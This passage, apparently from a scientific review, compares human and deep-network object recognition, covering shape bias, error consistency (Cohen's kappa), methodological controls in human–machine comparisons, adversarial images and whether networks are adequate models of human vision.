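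Experience with particular objects doesn't seem to account for people's preference for shape. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study by Malhotra and colleagues in which people and networks learned unfamiliar objects whose texture was a better guide to the category than their shape. Unlike the networks, people still relied on shape. The researchers suggested that people have a built-in tendency to learn from shape.

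### Counting shared errors

To measure shape bias, an experimenter must decide in advance which two cues to compare. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which needs no such decision. It measures whether two observers err on the same images more often than their accuracies alone predict. Wichmann linked this approach to David Green's 1964 call for a "molecular psychophysics" that would predict responses to individual stimuli as well as average scores. Green expected accuracy to become a poor way of judging models once they improved.

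Suppose two observers respond to the same images and get shares p₁ and p₂ of them right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), takes the amount by which the observed agreement exceeds this figure and divides it by the largest possible excess:

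κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is Cohen's kappa. Jacob Cohen published it in 1960, and psychologists and medical researchers use it to compare raters. It is 1 when two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Two observers who each get 80 of 100 images right would, by chance, both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, an expected agreement of 0.68. If they agree on 84 images, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They disagree on the other 16, and since each makes 20 errors, they must both be wrong on 12 of the same images, rather than the 4 expected by chance.

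The calculation of κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, this counts as agreement because both are wrong. A high κ also does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to two programs that sort a list by different methods and return the same result. A low κ is more informative, since observers with the same strategy should find the same images hard.

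κ is informative only if the observers make enough errors to compare and their accuracies aren't too far apart. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 55%, κ can't exceed about 0.12, even if the better observer makes errors only where the worse one does too. With the average accuracies in the silhouette experiment, 75% and 54%, the limit is about 0.56.

On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. People evidently found many of the same images hard, but ResNet-50 mostly failed on different ones. Agreement was even higher between networks than between people, despite large differences in the networks' design. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers.

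Higher accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably make a network's errors more like people's. Across sixteen networks, it had no measurable effect on how consistent their errors were with people's for cue-conflict images or line drawings. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, and less so on ordinary photographs.

The 2021 comparison found that networks that had caught up with people on distorted pictures only partly shared their errors. Wichmann and Geirhos report that even the best of the 52 networks was only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other. They concluded that networks with human-level robustness still seem to process images differently from people. Consistency with people had improved since 2020, when it was close to zero for cue-conflict images and line drawings, though the 2021 figure covers a wider range of pictures.

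### How much weight the measures can bear

A network can resemble people on one measure and not on another. The designers of CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections that feed information back through its layers, called it the best current model of the brain pathway for object recognition. It had the highest score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Yet its error consistency (κ) with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, almost the same as ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found at most a weak relation between error consistency and the Brain-Score measures. Brain-Score has since added measures based on error consistency.

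Error consistency is also an estimate from a limited number of images. For the κ of 0.5 in the example above, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.67 with 160 images, the number in the silhouette and line-drawing experiments. With 1,280 images, the interval is 0.44 to 0.56. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), whose code comes from Wichmann's laboratory, concludes that the gap between people and networks is probably real but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish one network from another.

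This weakens one of the comparisons in the 2020 paper. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had remarked that AlexNet, from 2012, was more consistent with people (κ = 0.080) than CORnet-S was (κ = 0.066). That difference is probably too small to support a ranking, but both values are much further below the human figure of 0.331. The 2025 study provides software that calculates confidence intervals and simulates observers with a chosen level of consistency, so researchers can work out before an experiment how many images they need.

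## When a comparison of humans and machines is fair

Error consistency can show that people and networks behave differently. The claim that they also process images differently needs the further argument that, because they gave different answers on the same task with the same pictures, something different must have happened inside them. That argument fails if the task or the pictures differed in a way that mattered, or if something incidental kept either the people or the networks from showing an ability they had.

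### Ability and behaviour

Psychologists who study babies and animals often ask whether a failure shows a missing ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that researchers should ask the same about machines. The argument uses a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

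A baby may drop a toy because it has poor control of its hands, not because it doesn't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore tested babies with puppet shows, which require no hand control, and the babies stared longer at objects that appeared to float. Removing a physical obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

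Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits or, where neither makes sense, adapting the task to each. Limits on people matter for some synthetic images that look like abstract patterns but are confidently labelled by networks as, for example, a crossword puzzle. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe grey bars on a swirling background. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the network's labels, and people picked the network's answer more often than they would by chance.

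This kind of limit can also make humans and machines look similar. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with machines was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. It fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

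### Controls that changed the conclusion

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Funke, Borowski and colleagues in Tübingen examined three published or plausible conclusions. They advise researchers to isolate the mechanism of interest, match the conditions for humans and machines, separate what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary, test whether a result holds in other settings, and resist reading human strategies into machines. Wichmann is not one of the authors, who include Brendel and Bethge, but they thank him for discussions.

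One case concerned how little of a picture an observer needs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs, or lowered their resolution, until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the critical step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average, while the figure for computer vision models fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. Ullman's group concluded that people use features that the models lack. But the group had chosen the smallest crops that people could recognise. When Funke and colleagues used a similar search to find the smallest crops that a network could recognise, the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by 0.99 at the critical step. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of people and the other is a single network's confidence. Still, the network also had a sharp limit, though it needed different parts of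 the picture.

In another case, a learner has to sort simple drawings of shapes by an unstated rule. Kim, Ricci and Serre had found that small networks could learn rules about position but not whether two shapes were the same, and suggested that the task probably requires feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory. Firestone treated this as the machine equivalent of Nim's failure, a difference that remains after a fair test. But the networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, on 28,000 images, and it did well on the same-different problems too.

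Feedback is therefore not necessary for these problems. People may still learn them faster. They needed six examples for one same-different problem, and with only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on such problems than on spatial ones. Firestone, who knew an earlier version of the result, called the solution inefficient. But an adult has had years of visual experience before seeing the first example, so the number of examples is not a fair measure of how efficiently people and networks learn.

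Similar behaviour can also mislead. Funke and colleagues tested whether people and a ResNet-50 could tell if a drawing contained a closed outline among scattered lines. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. But the network fell almost to chance on new drawings whose lines were thicker or a different colour, which suggests that it did not solve the task by following the line around, as people are thought to do.

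The group then trained a network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, which are too small to show whether an outline is closed. It still reached almost 90% accuracy. A short line with a loose end usually belonged to an open outline, because all the scattered lines were longer, so the drawings contained an accidental clue. ResNet-50 kept working when the group removed this clue, so it probably relied on something else. The patch network showed that the task didn't require following the outline, but not how ResNet-50 solved it.

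The evidence on the human side of this case is less complete. People were right 91% of the time when the lines were white instead of black, so that change did not trouble them. Funke and colleagues plausibly expected people to cope with the other changes too, but did not measure whether they did. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". The usual Tübingen design largely avoids this by measuring people's errors under the same distortions.

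### The 2018 distortion study under the same checks

Geirhos and colleagues describe several possible confounds in the supplement to their study. The main result was that people coped better than machines with distorted pictures, so a confound could help explain it only if it favoured people.

The choice of photographs favoured the networks, which had already trained on the undistorted originals, so it can't explain why people did better. Prior exposure is a harder problem in later studies, because the large web collections used for training may also contain the distortions.

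The brief exposure also made the task harder for people. It was meant to limit feedback in the brain, though the paper cites a critical assessment of the reasoning behind this. Any feedback that still occurred would have helped people, and could partly explain why they did better. Later experiments can't rule this out, because no exposure time or mask is known to remove feedback completely. But Noisy Student, which passed the human average in 2021, had no feedback connections either. Wichmann and Geirhos also point out that any network with feedback that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent, in which each repeated step becomes another layer.

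The observers were few and unrepresentative. Each experiment had three to six, all students aged 19 to 28. One was an author of the study, who took part in everything except the eidolon experiments. Young, practised observers may do better than most people, and an author may be unusually motivated. But people also did much better than the networks on eidolons, without the author taking part. With noise strong enough to bring the networks close to chance, people still got about 50 to 60% right. An unusually good group is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and the 2021 comparison had 90 observers.

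People also saw more of each picture in the first half of the study, which covered colour, contrast, uniform noise and eidolons. They saw 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224 and so missed about 23% of the area. In the second half, the experimenters reduced the whole picture to 224 by 224 pixels for both people and networks. People still did much better on blur, rotation and pictures showing only fine detail, so the crop can't explain the overall result.

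The image file format affected results mainly in the contrast experiment. The experimenters had saved the first pictures as JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space. When they switched to lossless PNGs, the networks did better at low contrast, and three people who repeated the experiment improved by an average of 2.68 percentage points. JPEG compression could have distorted the comparison at low contrast, where people's lead was small. It made no noteworthy difference to the networks' results on noise or eidolons, and the second half of the study used only PNGs.

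Adding up a network's probabilities within each category may also have favoured people, by pushing uncertain networks towards categories with many labels. This might help explain why ResNet-152 so often answered "dog" under phase noise, but it doesn't explain well why the same network preferred "bottle", a category with far fewer labels, under uniform noise. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch are a better check, because they had only sixteen outputs and so no probabilities to add up. The one trained on ordinary colour photographs still did worse than people on distorted pictures.

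Firestone suggests another possible cause, which the supplement does not discuss. Human eyes can't resolve the finest details of a picture, so people, unlike networks, can't learn to depend on them. This is a serious possibility for noise in the 2018 experiments, because each picture was 256 pixels wide and covered 3 degrees of the visual field, or about 0.7 arcminutes per pixel. Normal eyesight resolves details of about one arcminute, so the eye would have smoothed out some of the pixel-by-pixel noise that the network received in full.

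Blur in the eye favours people on noisy pictures and may account for part of their lead over networks there. It can't account for their lead on pictures showing only fine detail, where blur would be a handicap. Researchers could test the idea by training and testing networks on pictures blurred to match human eyesight. If the gap on noisy pictures then closed, the cause would lie more in the eye than in how the brain recognises objects. Whatever the cause, a network in a car would still fail on a noisy picture.

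### Can a tiny change fool a person?

Adversarial images make a fair comparison harder because experimenters can't search for them in the same way for humans and networks. They can calculate how every pixel affects a network's answer and then change the pixels in the way that should disrupt that answer most. They can't do this calculation for a person, whose answers also vary from one trial to the next.

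Wichmann and Geirhos insist on the definition used in machine learning. Suppose a classifier f gives an image i its correct label l. An adversarial image adds a small change, δ, such that

f(i + δ) ≠ l, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε is the size limit, and p determines how to measure size. If p is infinity, the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. The attack must work on arbitrary images. This excludes merely difficult photographs, ambiguous figures such as the rabbit-duck, and visual illusions, because they depend on particular pictures.

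An attack that changes pixels by at most 1% of the range from black to white can make a ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no change of that size could make a person mistake bananas for a crocodile, and call this the "crocodile conjecture". To refute it, an experimenter would have to offer a choice between banana and crocodile, show the picture in the centre of vision for at least 100 to 200 ms, and keep every change within 1%. Wichmann and Geirhos admit that the answer is strictly unknown, but argue that such a small change can't significantly alter an object's shape, which people rely on heavily to recognise it.

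Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several networks at once, each receiving its input through a simulated retina, and found that people who saw the pictures very briefly also made more errors. Firestone took this as evidence that part of the difference between people and machines lies in the eye. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the effect is real but not that these are adversarial images for humans. The pictures appeared for only 63 to 71 ms and extended well into peripheral vision. The changes were of intermediate size, people had to choose between similar things such as a dog and a cat, and they were wrong about a quarter of the time even without the changes.

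Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different category, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, whether or not either contained one. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, within the conjecture's limit, people chose the version the networks predicted on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. For a network not used to make the pictures, the figure was 85.3%.

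The effect on people is small but reliable, so they are at least slightly sensitive to these changes. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the pictures didn't appear to change category. When people only had to name the object, they made relatively few errors even with changes eight times as large.

The effects were much larger in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They used adversarially trained networks to change the pictures. People saw each picture for 200 ms and chose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main range, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the change aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes made with a standard network had almost no effect.

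These changes were larger than the conjecture allows. Gaziv and colleagues measured size by squaring the change to each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Their pictures had 150,528 values, so changing every value by 0.01 gives a total of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The 60% result required a total of 30, and a 10% chance of choosing the target required about 9. The results therefore don't contradict the conjecture, but whether adversarial changes are a problem only for networks depends on where one sets the limit. The changes that fooled people were only about twice as large as those that fooled one kind of adversarially trained network to the same degree.

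### Networks as models of human vision

Researchers also disagree about what such differences mean for using networks as scientific models. In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed the idea that networks are the best models of human vision. They described many psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, and argued that modellers should try to explain experiments that vary one factor to test a hypothesis, rather than compete to make the best predictions.

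Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that some researchers had exaggerated and that important differences remained. But they saw no evidence that future networks couldn't overcome at least some of them. A network trained to label still photographs was never likely to reproduce every effect in visual psychology, and many of these effects also have no successful rival model that can take an image as input. The three researchers wanted models that both predict and explain. They valued the ability to take an image as input because anyone can then give the model a new picture and check its answer, which makes the model easier to prove wrong.

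Bowers and colleagues responded that they had not recommended abandoning networks and that they expected networks to play an important part in modelling vision. This narrowed the disagreement to what models are for and how to judge their resemblance to people.

Wichmann and Geirhos also warn against drawing general conclusions from one network's failure. A single success proves that a network can do a task, but a failure may be due to the particular architecture, training data or training method. The same-different problems are one example, and the 2018 result on noise, which later networks overturned, is another. It is therefore hard to refute networks as a class by experiment, but a particular network can still fail as a model of human vision, even if a later one succeeds.

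In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They imagined two sets of pictures. The first would contain adversarial images and objects from slightly unusual angles, which people would recognise well but on which networks could score zero. The second would contain distorted photographs chosen because people found them hard and networks found them easy. They argued that such opposite results would be impossible if people and networks recognised images in similar ways.

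Choosing pictures that favour one side is a fair way to show that a difference exists, but it can't show how large the difference is on ordinary pictures. The evidence on unusual angles has this limitation. In one study that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, experimenters searched for the views on which networks performed worst, and most networks' accuracy fell from 70–80% to below 20%. The claim that people find these views easy rests on Wichmann and Geirhos's own impression of the published examples.

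Wichmann and Geirhos called their conclusion a snapshot. Part of it soon needed qualification, because by December 2023 Wichmann and colleagues were citing networks with a shape bias similar to people's.
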